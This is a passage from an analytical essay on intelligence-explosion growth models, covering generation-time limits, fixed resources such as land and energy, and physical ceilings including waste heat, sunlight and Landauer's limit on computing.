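Ord thinks it plausible that generation times will reach a floor while each round still improves AI by a roughly constant proportion. An intelligence explosion would then begin with exponential progress at the pace of human research. As AI took over the work, generation times would fall and growth would become superexponential. Once generation times stopped falling, growth would be exponential again, now at the pace of machine research, until AI approached some ceiling and progress levelled off.

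In the example with a one-month floor, the acceleration ends in month 46.5, when speed is only 32 times its starting level. If speed can rise at most about a millionfold, the machine-speed exponential then lasts 15 months and supplies nearly all of the gain. Most of an explosion's growth could therefore come after the growth rate has stopped rising.

The ceiling might be well below the best intelligence that physics allows, because training data, neural networks or silicon chips could reach their own limits first. If the proportional gain per round kept increasing, the machine-speed phase would be a Type I path until it reached the ceiling.

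The acceleration may already have begun. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, Anthropic reported in August that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. However, that figure measures a share of the work, and a company could automate much more of its research without shortening its training runs.

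### Infinities that come from the measure

An infinite mean time between failures requires only a perfect success rate. Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per failure follows a hyperbola, starting at 10 and reaching 20 in month 5, 100 in month 9 and infinity in month 10. Over the same ten months, the success rate rises in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

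Ord compares this to the early mathematics of black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description had a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact of the coordinates. The "time horizon", a widely used AI measure from the research organization METR, has a similar weakness. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete with a given reliability. An infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test. The system might still be poor at learning from few examples, or at anything else the test leaves out.

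The choice of units can also change the apparent type of growth. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds. Taking logarithms likewise turns double-exponential growth into ordinary exponential growth, so a Type I explosion in one measure of intelligence may not be one in another. A Type II explosion is still Type II after taking logarithms, because the logarithm of a quantity becomes infinite when the quantity does. Units are less of a problem for economic output, which has more natural units than intelligence.

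### A delay without steps

The result does not depend on treating progress as a staircase. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, keep a continuous research equation but assume that new software takes a time D to deploy:

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × A(t−D)^λ

New ideas are available to every researcher at once, but AI researchers run on software from D months ago. During the first D months, research effort depends only on software that existed at the start, so A cannot become infinite. The same is true of every later period of D months. If λ is greater than β, the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of λ/β every D months, which is a Type I explosion.

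As an example, Li and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from the GovAI paper and start at a growth rate equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months. Without a delay, A reaches infinity after about 17 months. With a three-month delay, A always stays finite, and its logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof applies to this arrangement of the delay, but not to a system that also has an instantaneous feedback channel.

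A can still reach infinity when technology improves in discrete steps. Li and colleagues also study improvements that arrive one at a time, at random moments, and more often as technology advances. If there is no minimum wait between improvements and λ exceeds β, A is certain to reach infinity, and the randomness affects only when it does.

### How short a loop can be

The case against Type II growth therefore depends on the minimum generation time. Ord points out that AI's feedback loops range from seconds to decades. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds, but if the model stays the same, the improvements soon run out. Better training methods take months to produce results, and a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. AI might shorten its own training time, but Ord expects this to reach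 a limit too.

This is a judgement about engineering, and Ord does not estimate the limit. Because no signal travels faster than light, a machine of a given size must need some minimum time for each round of improvement, but that time could be a tiny fraction of a second. A minimum that short would rule out Type II growth in theory but hardly slow growth in practice.

The GovAI paper's calculation shows where the limit might begin to matter. As Li and colleagues describe it, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. The first nine take about 17 months, the ninth takes only 16 days, and the infinitely many that remain would have to fit into the next seven weeks. If each doubling required a newly trained model and training still took a month, the series would break down at the seventh doubling, which would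 have to take less than a month.

### Many loops at once

An economy has many feedback loops running at once. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three in AI development alone, based on software, chip technology and chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models links between research in different sectors, and between research and output, which pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. Ord counts it among the models that use continuous equations, so it does not settle what effect a minimum generation time would have.

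Overlapping loops would make progress smoother, but they would not remove the delay. If 365 laboratories each needed a year to complete a round and started on successive days, an improvement would arrive every day, but each would still take a year to contribute to another. The total would rise almost continuously, with a fixed delay, much as in Li and colleagues' equation. Type II growth requires at least one loop that can keep producing gains as its generation time shrinks towards zero.

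Even then, growth might explode in only part of the economy. Sandberg notes that Solomonoff's equations describe one technological community, not technological growth in general. Software could improve every hour while a factory still took a year to build. If output could not double in less than a year, Economy C would leave its Type II path in year 97, with output about 1,000 times its original level. Its output would then double once a year.

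### Why a finite record cannot settle the type

In the example with a one-month floor, the first 46.5 months are identical to those of a path that becomes infinite in month 48. An observer with perfect data from that period could not determine which path the computers were on. The theorem's two sums have the same weakness as the integral test, because they include all future rounds.

Even the simpler task of telling acceleration from steady exponential growth can take a long time. Li and colleagues consider an observer who sees every improvement, knows the initial rate at which improvements arrive, and knows exactly how much each one would raise that rate if growth were accelerating. With the values from the GovAI paper and improvements of 1% each, the observer needs to see 130 improvements to keep the chance of error at 5%. That takes about 6.6 months and leaves an average of ten months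 before the blow-up date. If each improvement doubles software quality, nine are enough, but they take about 17 months and leave less than two months. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily slight, no fixed number of observations is enough.

Generation times can show whether a loop is approaching a floor on how long each round takes, even while its output is still accelerating. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report these times, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

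## Growth models with land or energy in fixed supply

Machines would still need land, energy and metals even if they did every task and improved one another without delay. Growth models represent such inputs by a fixed factor, W. Its effect on an explosion depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between W and other inputs. If the elasticity is above one, machines can replace the resource, and its fixed supply prevents neither type of explosion. Trammell and Korinek consider that too optimistic and take an elasticity of exactly one as their main case. If the elasticity stays below one, the resource eventually sets a ceiling on output.

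### When land keeps a constant share of income

With Cobb-Douglas production and every task automated, output is

Y = A K^α W^(1−α)

where 1 − α is the resource share. Suppose that share is 5%. Doubling the number of machines on the same land then lowers the output of each machine by 3.4%. Technology that improves by 1% a year makes up for this loss in about three and a half years, so the stock of machines can go on doubling every three and a half years, which is growth of 20% a year. In general, the economy settles at

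growth rate of output = g_A / (1 − α)

where g_A is the growth rate of technology. The same formula gives 1.5% a year if capital's share is 33%, close to its historical value, because labour is then scarce as well as land. Automation raises growth more than tenfold in this example, but the new rate is constant. A fixed factor with even a tiny share of income therefore turns the Type I explosion of the fully automated economy into ordinary exponential growth.

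Trammell and Korinek call this a technicality when α is close to one. The accuracy of that description depends on the period considered, because the economy approaches its final growth rate slowly. The table below assumes that machines take over every task in year 0, technology improves by 1% a year, the economy invests 25% of its output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and a unit of capital initially yields 0.3 units of output a year.

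| Year | Growth with a 5% resource share | Growth with no fixed factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 6.8% | 8.4% |
| 100 | 10.5% | 16% |
| 200 | 16% | 51% |
| 300 | 19% | 147% |

The two economies look much alike for the first fifty years, with growth accelerating in both, but after two centuries they have little in common. Growth can also exceed 20%. If machines were so productive that a unit of capital yielded two units of output a year, growth would start at 44% and then slow towards 20%.

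Without technological progress, the fixed factor matters more. With the same saving and depreciation rates, output rises to about 2,200 times its starting level and then stops because all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines, whereas an economy with no fixed factor would grow at 2.5% a year forever.

The economist Robin Hanson gave early numerical estimates for this case in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). The model does not mention land, but it assumes diminishing returns to all inputs together. Hanson chose this assumption to avoid faster-than-exponential growth, so the lack of an explosion is not a finding. Trammell and Korinek later restated the model with land as the missing input. In Hanson's main example, the exponents on labour, computers and other capital sum to 0.77, leaving 0.23 for whatever is fixed. General technology improves by 1% a year and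 the price of computers halves every two years. World output grows by 4.3% a year while people do most of the work, and by 45% a year once machines can do it.

Growth is more than twice as fast here as in the 5% example, even though the fixed factor has a much larger weight, because computers keep getting cheaper. If their price stopped falling, the machine economy in Hanson's example would grow by only 4.3% a year, so cheaper computers account for about 41 of the 45 percentage points. Work that customers want only from people slows growth. If such work keeps 5% of output, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

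*The AI Industrial Explosion*, an analysis of how fast an automated economy could grow with current production methods, argues that once labour is automated, no combination of resource constraints and construction lags could bring growth down to the few percentage points that most economists predict. On this view, anyone who forecasts slow growth is in effect forecasting that full automation will not happen. The Cobb-Douglas model supports this only if machines can multiply quickly. In the table, a fully automated economy is still growing by less than 7% a year after 50 years. If each unit of capital yielded 0.6 units of output instead of 0.3, growth would start at 10.5%. In the early decades, growth therefore depends more on how fast factories can copy themselves than on the resource share.

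### When machines also do the research

In the examples so far, technology improves at its own pace however many machines there are. If machines do the research, every doubling of their number also doubles research effort. With a resource share of 5%, ξ = 1 and β = 3, technology must rise by 3.5% after each doubling to restore the machines' productivity, and that rise makes further research 11% harder. But research effort has doubled, so each loss of productivity is easier to make up than the one before.

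This is why a small resource share does not prevent a Type II explosion. The condition for one, ξ/(1−α) > β, can also be written as a limit on the resource share:

resource share < ξ/β

With ξ = 1 and β = 3, the limit is one third. A share of 5% would stop the explosion only if capital contributed very little to research (ξ of 0.15 or less). Trammell and Korinek conclude that such a resource constraint will not prevent hyperbolic growth if production is fully automated and capital has any non-negligible share in research.

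A larger resource share makes the explosion more gradual. An economy growing at 20% a year would be 25 years from its blow-up date with no fixed factor, about 29 years with a resource share of 5%, 55 years with a share of 20%, and 205 years with a share of 30%. The date is later because the growth rate rises less with each doubling of output, by 6.5% at a share of 20% and by 1.7% at a share of 30%. At a share of exactly one third, growth is exponential, and above that it slows over time.

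Hanson found a similar switch in a version of the model where technology improves with experience of production. With parameters chosen to match the familiar pace of growth, world output doubles every 16 years when human labour has an exponent of 0.25. If computers take over enough work to lower that exponent to 0.241, output doubles every 13 months. At 0.24, no steady growth rate exists and growth keeps accelerating, even though the fixed input still has an exponent of 0.23. Hanson preferred the version where technology improves at a constant rate, to be conservative. Whether land stops an explosion in a Cobb-Douglas model therefore depends more on how the modeller treats research than on land itself.

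### When nothing can replace the resource

Under Cobb-Douglas production, output can grow a millionfold on the same flow of energy, with each unit using a millionth as much energy as before. A Type II path would need infinite output from a finite flow. If making and moving things takes some minimum amount of energy, the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs must at some point fall below one.

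Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz in which land and the other inputs are gross complements throughout. At first land is plentiful and earns a small share of income. Investment goes partly into equipment and partly into robots that replace workers, and wages stagnate. Later, land becomes the binding constraint. Output stops growing, landowners' share of income approaches one, and wages fall to zero.

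The constant-elasticity production function shows where output stops. Let M stand for everything except the resource, ε for the elasticity of substitution and θ for today's resource share, and measure Y, W and M in units that make each of them equal to one today:

Y = [θW^ρ + (1 − θ)M^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

If ε is below one, ρ is negative, so M^ρ shrinks towards zero as M grows. With unlimited machines and W still equal to one, only the first term inside the brackets remains:

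highest possible output = θ^(1/ρ) = (1/θ)^(ε/(1−ε))

For a resource share of 5%, 1/θ is 20. The next table shows the ceiling as a multiple of today's output, with a share of 2.5% for comparison.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling with a 5% share | Ceiling with a 2.5% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 160,000 | 2.6 million |

The elasticity matters far more than the share. Halving the share multiplies the ceiling by at most 16 in this table, while raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies it by thousands. With an elasticity of 0.9 and a 5% share, the ceiling is about 500 billion times today's output, and some physical limit would surely stop growth first. The small share of income that natural resources earn today is therefore weak evidence that they will allow an explosion, since a 5% share is compatible with a ceiling of twice today's output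 or 160,000 times it, depending on the elasticity.

The calculation also assumes that the elasticity is constant. It could fall as the economy used up the easy ways of saving energy, or rise as people invented new ones. Unlimited machines are an extreme case, because machines wear out. With an elasticity of 0.5, no technological progress and the saving and depreciation rates used above, output stops growing at 7.3 times its starting level instead of 20, when the capital stock has grown elevenfold.

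This result does not depend on the details of automation. Trammell and Korinek point out that any production function, even one that would otherwise explode, can be placed inside a larger one that combines its output with a scarce resource. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is low, the resource limits output in the long run whatever happens in the inner function. In their summary of the models, full automation under such a constraint brings the economy to its long-run level of output sooner but does not change that level. A Type II explosion in the inner function would bring the economy there at a finite date and then have no further effect.

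### Technology that makes the resource go further

The ceiling rises if people learn to get more from the same resource, for example through crops with higher yields or chips that do more calculations per unit of electricity. Trammell and Korinek represent this by a second kind of technology, Z, so that the economy behaves as if it had ZW units of the resource instead of W. If Z increases tenfold, so does the ceiling. Once machines are abundant, output is approximately

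Y = ZW

up to a constant, and it can grow only as fast as Z does.

Full automation of production and research then no longer guarantees even steady growth. The growth rate of Z is proportional to Z^(λ−β), as in an economy that has automated only its research. If λ is greater than β, output can still follow a Type II path. If λ is less than β, growth slows.

With λ = 1 and β = 3, for instance, an economy that reaches this stage while growing at 10% a year takes 15 years to double its output. The next doubling takes 60 years, and the third takes 240. Output keeps growing indefinitely, but so slowly that the economy has stagnated in ordinary terms.

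The relevant values of λ and β are those for research on land, energy and materials. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that λ/β may be about five in semiconductors and above one in software, compared with one third for the economy as a whole. An explosion in those two fields would do little to raise the ceiling unless it also produced better ways to grow food, smelt metals or generate power. Some of the progress might help, since faster chips use less electricity per calculation, but better software would reduce the heat needed to make steel only if someone used it to find a new process.

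If the number of useful technologies is finite, Z has a maximum and the ceiling is permanent. Output then stops growing, whereas an economy without scarce resources could still grow at a constant rate.

Past growth gives some support to the view that Z has been important. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs are often well below one over short periods but rise with the length of the period. Trammell and Korinek take this to suggest that the resource share has remained low only because people kept developing technology that saves resources. To hold the share constant, Z must grow as fast as output. An economy growing by 20% a year instead of 3% would therefore have to make nearly seven years of ordinary progress in such technology every year.

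Fast growth could run into limits that slow growth avoids, because substituting away from a scarce resource takes time. When electricity prices rise, a factory owner can do little this month but can install more efficient equipment when the old machines wear out. If output doubles every three years and equipment lasts for twenty, the low short-run elasticity of substitution matters more, and so does the low ceiling on output that it implies. But as a resource becomes expensive, research into saving it becomes more profitable, and automated researchers might do that research much faster. Robots could also replace old equipment sooner. The models do not show which effect is stronger, because they usually take the elasticity as given instead of deriving it from how long equipment takes to replace.

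### Essential tasks and the laws of nature

A bottleneck task can limit output just as a scarce resource can. Aghion and colleagues raised this objection to the idea of an output explosion driven by superintelligence, arguing that growth depends on "what is essential but hard to improve". They suggest that the hardest limits may come from natural laws, such as the second law of thermodynamics, rather than from a lack of intelligence.

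In their example of power plants, Carnot's theorem caps efficiency at a level that depends only on the temperatures between which the engine runs. With steam at 600°C and cooling water at 20°C, it is 66%. A plant that already reaches 45% could thus improve by a factor of at most 1.5, however clever its designers. (The theorem does not apply to wind turbines or solar panels, which have limits of their own.)

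A limit on efficiency does not by itself limit output, because machines can build more power plants as long as fuel is plentiful. The argument from natural laws is much stronger when combined with a fixed factor. In the equation Y = ZW, a finite supply of energy fixes W, and laws such as Carnot's theorem put a maximum on Z, so output Y also has a maximum. If only one of these limits held, output could still grow through the other variable.

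This also explains why a scarce resource can constrain output more tightly than human labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can rise a hundredfold if people still do a tenth of all tasks, because workers from the automated tasks can move to the remaining ones. If instead a fixed resource earns a tenth of income, output can rise only tenfold, because no more of the resource can be moved in from elsewhere.

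Aghion and colleagues cite Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, as a warning. Computing has improved rapidly for decades, yet economic growth has not accelerated and may have slowed, so enormous progress in one activity need not speed up an economy in which other activities are essential. This history is less informative about full automation, because people were still doing most of the other tasks. The fixed number of workers, rather than the laws of physics, may have held growth back.

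### The order in which a slowdown appears

In these models, the slowdown in growth comes last. An example is the automated economy in which technology improves machines by 2% a year, with the same saving and depreciation as before, but with a fixed resource added. The resource earns 5% of income, and its elasticity of substitution with everything else is 0.5. If resource-saving technology does not improve, output cannot rise above 20 times its initial level. The price in the table is what a unit of the resource earns, measured in units of output.

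| Year | Output | Resource price | Resource share | Growth rate | Growth rate with no fixed factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 8% | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 2.9 | 8.4 | 14% | 6.0% | 8.2% |
| 30 | 5.3 | 28 | 26% | 5.6% | 10.7% |
| 40 | 8.6 | 73 | 43% | 4.0% | 13.7% |
| 60 | 14 | 200 | 71% | 1.4% | 22% |

The resource's price immediately starts rising by more than 8% a year, and the resource share nearly triples in twenty years. Growth keeps accelerating until about year 22 because better machines more than offset the shrinking effect of adding other inputs. A 1% increase in every other input raises output by 0.95% when the resource share is 5%, and by 0.86% when it is 14%. By year 60, the same increase raises output by less than 0.3%.

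An observer in year 20 would see growth at its highest rate so far and might take the economy for an early Type I explosion. The resource share would be the best clue that it was not. A rising price is more ambiguous, because the price of land also rises under Cobb-Douglas production, in step with output, and there it is compatible with growth of 20% a year for ever. The price rises faster than output only if the resource share is rising too. (The sale price of land could move earlier than either, since investors who expected higher rents would bid for it in advance.)

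Automated research would delay the peak in the growth rate. Trammell and Korinek argue that growth starts to slow only when the resource share has risen so far that the condition for hyperbolic growth no longer holds. With ξ = 1 and β = 3, that happens at a share of one third. Starting from 5%, the share reaches one third when output is 1.6 times its present level if the elasticity of substitution is 0.2, 6.7 times if it is 0.5, and about 2,000 times if it is 0.8. Even in a model with a firm ceiling, automating both production and research could therefore cause a long period of accelerating growth before the slowdown, unless the elasticity is very low.

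## Physical calculations of the room for growth

A growth model can show that a fixed resource stops growth at some level, but the level itself has to come from physics and measurement. The usual calculation compares a physical ceiling with present use and then asks how long growth would take to close the gap:

k = ln(ceiling / present use)

years left = k / r

The time left before growth reaches a limit is k/r, where r is the growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by current use. If a town uses a tenth of the water its river can supply, k is ln 10, or 2.3. The town reaches the limit in 115 years if its water use grows by 2% a year, and in 23 years if it grows by 10%. If the river could supply twice as much water, k would rise by 0.69, which would add about 35 years at 2% growth but only seven at 10%.

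### From sunlight on Earth to other stars

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, apply this method to the world's energy use. They put present use at 633 exajoules (EJ) a year, or an average of 20 trillion watts, and compare it with five upper limits. The years below are k divided by the growth rate.

| Ceiling | k | Years at 1% | Years at 3% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
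| All sunlight that reaches Earth | 9.1 | 910 | 300 | 60 |
| Waste heat that brings Earth's surface to 100°C | 10.0 | 1,000 | 330 | 67 |
| All deuterium in the oceans | 19.3 to 22.0 | 1,930 | 680 | 147 |
| The Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 3,060 | 1,020 | 204 |
| Expansion at the speed of light | 43.6 to 35.5 | 4,360 | 1,340 | 237 |

Deuterium is a form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors. The oceans hold enough for 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use, but if energy use grew by 1% a year, it would run out in less than 2,000 years. If that growth were confined to Earth, its waste heat would boil the oceans long before the deuterium ran out.

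The last row concerns a civilization that spreads in all directions and collects the light of every star it reaches. Its energy supply grows with the volume of the sphere it occupies, so each 1% increase in radius adds about 3%. The edge of the sphere cannot move faster than light. At a radius of 100 light-years, the radius can therefore grow by at most 1% a year, and energy use by at most 3%. The maximum annual growth in energy use falls to 1% at 300 light-years and 0.1% at 3,000.

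A supply that rises with the cube of time has a growth rate of 3/t, which falls towards zero, so exponential growth cannot last even in space, as Sandberg noted. Faster growth also reaches the limit at a smaller radius, which is only 20 light-years for growth of 15% a year. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the space within that radius contains about 130 times the Sun's output, compared with about 440,000 times within 300 light-years. The real supply would grow more slowly still at great distances, because most of the Milky Way's stars lie in a thin disc.

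### What is growing at 15%

Nachtrieb and Smith take their 15% growth rate from the recent growth in data centres' power demand and apply it to all world energy use. But world energy use grew by 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024. At that rate, it would take about 420 years to reach the sunlight ceiling, rather than 60.

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (1.7 EJ) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is 0.3% of world energy use, and it includes data centres not used for AI. Their electricity use grew 17% that year, against 3% for all electricity, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projects growth of about 15% a year, but only for data centres and only from 2024 to 2030, when they would use just under 3% of the world's electricity.

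Suppose instead that data centres start from 1.7 EJ and grow by 15% a year, while all other energy use grows by 2%. Total use then grows by an average of only 2.4% a year over the first 30 years. Data centres use more energy than everything else combined after 45 years, and the total reaches the sunlight ceiling after about 100. Starting from the right base delays reaching the ceiling by only 40 years.

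The more doubtful assumption is that 15% growth would continue for so long. While data centres are small, they can grow by taking a larger share of the world's power supply and investment. Once they use most of the world's energy, they can grow by 15% only if the whole energy system grows nearly as fast. Nachtrieb and Smith accept that rising electricity prices could slow AI before it reaches any physical limit. In their simulation, AI demand grows by 15% and other demand by 2%, solar panels cover Earth's surface by about 2100, and deuterium runs out in 2200.

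### Damage from waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the warming with a simple energy balance. With Earth's average temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C), their formula becomes

warming = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

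where Q is waste heat in watts per square metre and 238 is the sunlight that Earth absorbs, in the same units. Q is now about 0.04, while the greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7. Waste heat is thus a negligible cause of warming today, but 85 times as much would warm the planet by 1°C.

The next table applies the formula to energy from fuels such as coal, uranium or deuterium. Balbi and Lingam took the first three thresholds from earlier research on ecosystems, heat stress and planetary climates.

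| Warming | Consequence | Energy use, as a multiple of today's | k | Years at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | possible collapse of biodiversity | 520 | 6.3 | 210 |
| 12°C | large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals | 1,100 | 7.0 | 230 |
| 42°C | Earth starts to lose its water | 4,400 | 8.4 | 280 |
| 85°C | water boils at the surface | 11,000 | 9.3 | 310 |

Nachtrieb and Smith's boiling point is therefore a poor guide to how much energy people could safely use. At 3% growth, the first threshold comes about 125 years before their date for boiling, and at 15% it comes 25 years before. Their k of 10.0 is also slightly too high, because it corresponds to a starting temperature of 255 kelvin (−18°C), which Earth would have without a greenhouse effect.

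Even 6°C may come sooner than the table suggests. For industrial regions with 1.2 watts of waste heat per square metre, the formula gives 0.36°C of warming, but more detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. The formula also assumes that the atmosphere doesn't change, although warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

Solar power avoids part of the problem, because sunlight heats the planet whether or not anyone collects it. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, a speculative essay by Zhu and Zhu (2026), calls solar and wind power thermodynamically safe for this reason, but solar panels do add some heat, because they are dark and absorb light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam find that perfect black panels would add 0.3 units of heat for each unit of energy they supplied, if the surface beneath them reflected as much as Earth does on average.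 This raises k by 1.2, which allows 40 more years of growth at 3%.

By the same reasoning, panels that turn only a fifth of the light into electricity would add 1.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity. They would add much less over dark ground or open sea. But if an economy collected all the sunlight that reaches Earth, the planet would reflect none of it, and its surface would warm by 27°C. An economy would pass two of the thresholds for harm before it reached the first ceiling in Nachtrieb and Smith's table.

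People could offset some waste heat by reflecting more sunlight into space, though that would leave less for solar power. They could also move energy-intensive work off the planet. Zhu and Zhu point out that machines are hard to cool in space, because a vacuum carries away no heat and they have to radiate all of it. At 27°C, a data centre in orbit would need about 1.1 square kilometres of two-sided radiators for each gigawatt. The radiators would make computing in orbit more expensive, but heat released there would not warm Earth's surface in the same way.

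### How much energy and land are left

Published estimates of how far energy use could expand range from about 1,000-fold to 9,000-fold, but most of the disagreement comes from differences in what they count. Nachtrieb and Smith count the sunlight that arrives at the top of the atmosphere and get a ceiling of 8,600 times present use. Trammell and Korinek count the sunlight that reaches the surface and find that people use less than one five-thousandth of it. Clouds and air stop nearly half of the light, so the two figures agree fairly well.

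Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give the lowest estimate in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments for and against growth of 30% a year. They divide 4.4 × 10¹⁶ watts of sunlight by 4 × 10¹³ watts of energy use to get about 1,000. Their figure for sunlight is a quarter of the usual one. It equals the average sunlight per square metre of Earth's surface multiplied by the area of Earth's disc, which is a quarter of the surface area, so someone probably divided by four twice. Their figure for energy use is about twice Nachtrieb and Smith's. Correcting both raises the estimate to 8,800.

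An eightfold error of this kind shifts the date when growth reaches the limit by 70 years at 3% growth and by 14 years at 15%. The amount of energy people could actually collect matters more. Solar panels covering all the land on Earth, including farms and forests, and turning a fifth of the light into electricity would supply somewhat less than 300 times present energy use. Fuels could provide more, but waste heat becomes dangerous at around 500 times present use. On Earth, both sources therefore face serious problems at a few hundred times present use, well below the headline figures.

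Land leaves less room for growth. Erdil and Besiroglu put built-up land at about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so it could expand 67-fold, giving a k of 4.2. At 3% growth, built-up land would cover all habitable land in 140 years. This limit is softer than waste heat, because people can build upwards, on deserts or at sea. It would apply sooner if people wanted to keep their farms and forests.

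Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that energy and land leave room for output to rise about a hundredfold without any improvement in efficiency. That would allow 18 years of growth at 30% a year, or 16 years using their exact figure for land, so these limits do not by themselves prevent a period of very fast growth. Metals may not add a separate limit. Trammell and Korinek note that the rare-earth metals used in electronics are spread thinly through Earth's crust, so an economy with enough energy could keep mining and refining them.

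### The least energy a computation can use

These ceilings limit energy, but better technology can get more output from each joule. For most industries, physics provides no general way to calculate how much more. Computing is an exception because, by Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. Erasing means resetting a memory cell to a standard value, whatever it held before. The minimum is proportional to temperature and is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 27°C.

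Present machines use far more energy than the theoretical minimum for erasing bits. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, estimate that a language model uses about 1.8 joules to produce a token, which is a word or part of a word. Erasing the 12 bits that they assign to a token would take at least 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so the model uses about 5 × 10¹⁹ times the minimum. But a model performs around a trillion arithmetic operations for each token, and each operation erases many bits. For a single logic gate, Litowitz and colleagues put the gap at a factor of 10³ to 10⁶. Closing the rest of the gap would require producing the same token with vastly fewer operations, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

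Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that ordinary chips could reach at most 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at four-bit precision, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. Each operation would still use roughly 70,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times that minimum to store a bit reliably, because random thermal motion would otherwise flip it. An operation also switches many transistors and charges the wires between them, and the energy needed to charge each millimetre of wire hardly falls as chips shrink.

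The 200-fold estimate is rough. For transistor switching alone, Ho and colleagues' range runs from 3.3 × 10¹⁴ to 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled every two years. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take about 15 years and end in the late 2030s.

Designs that use reversible logic, which Ho and colleagues leave out, might go further. These circuits avoid erasing information and recover much of their energy. Landauer's limit does not apply to a step that erases nothing, but reversible circuits would require a substantial redesign of today's chips. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that a machine can reach Landauer's limit only by staying in equilibrium throughout, so any erasure that finishes in a finite time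 must use more energy.

Some hardware cannot reach Landauer's limit, however slowly it runs. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports an experiment on the type of cell used in most computers' main memory. Erasing a bit took more energy than the limit even when the erasure was effectively infinitely slow, because the cells' circuit could not start from thermal equilibrium.

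If data centres could use all the sunlight that reaches Earth, about three million times their present energy use, with chips 200 times as efficient, they could do about 600 million times as much computing as today. If computing doubled every year, it would reach this ceiling in 29 years. Energy would account for nearly 22 of the doublings and better chips for fewer than eight. In the equation Y = ZW from the models with a scarce resource, chip efficiency is part of Z, and the 200-fold gain adds 5.3 to k.

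### The three economies and the sunlight ceiling

The formula k/r works only for a constant growth rate, so it applies to Economy A of the opening example but not to Economies B and C, whose growth accelerates. The dates for B and C come from the formulas for their output. The table assumes that all three economies start from the world's present use of energy and land, and that this use rises in proportion to output.

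| Ceiling | Multiple of present use | Economy A (exponential) | Economy B (Type I) | Economy C (Type II) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All habitable land built up | 67 | year 210 | year 82 | year 88 |
| 6°C of warming from waste heat | 520 | year 313 | year 99 | year 96 |
| All sunlight that reaches Earth | 8,600 | year 453 | year 115 | year 99 |
| The Sun's whole output | 1.9 × 10¹³ | year 1,529 | year 173 | 12 minutes before year 100 |

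Economy C reaches the sunlight ceiling about 13 months before its blow-up date, when it is growing by 186% a year. At that point, half of its energy supply would have to come from equipment built in the previous five or six months. Economy B is growing by 20% a year when it reaches the same ceiling, and its last doubling takes three and a half years. In year 90, Economy C is still using little more than 1% of the sunlight, so comparing its use with the ceiling would give little sign of how soon growth had to stop.

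The two explosive economies switch order in the land row. Economy B fills the habitable land about five years before Economy C because B is still larger at that point. If land is the first resource to run short, a Type I explosion can reach its limit earlier than a Type II explosion that began at the same growth rate.

The 12-minute figure in the last row is unrealistic. By then Economy C would have to double its output every three and a half minutes, while light takes about eight minutes to travel from the Sun to Earth. No economy spread around the Sun could coordinate growth or build equipment that quickly, so Economy C would have to leave its Type II path well before it used the Sun's whole output.

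Energy use can grow more slowly than output. If energy per unit of output fell by 1% a year, Economy A would take 907 years to reach the sunlight ceiling, twice as long as before. Economy B would take six years longer and Economy C five months longer.

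## Statistical evidence on output, energy and land

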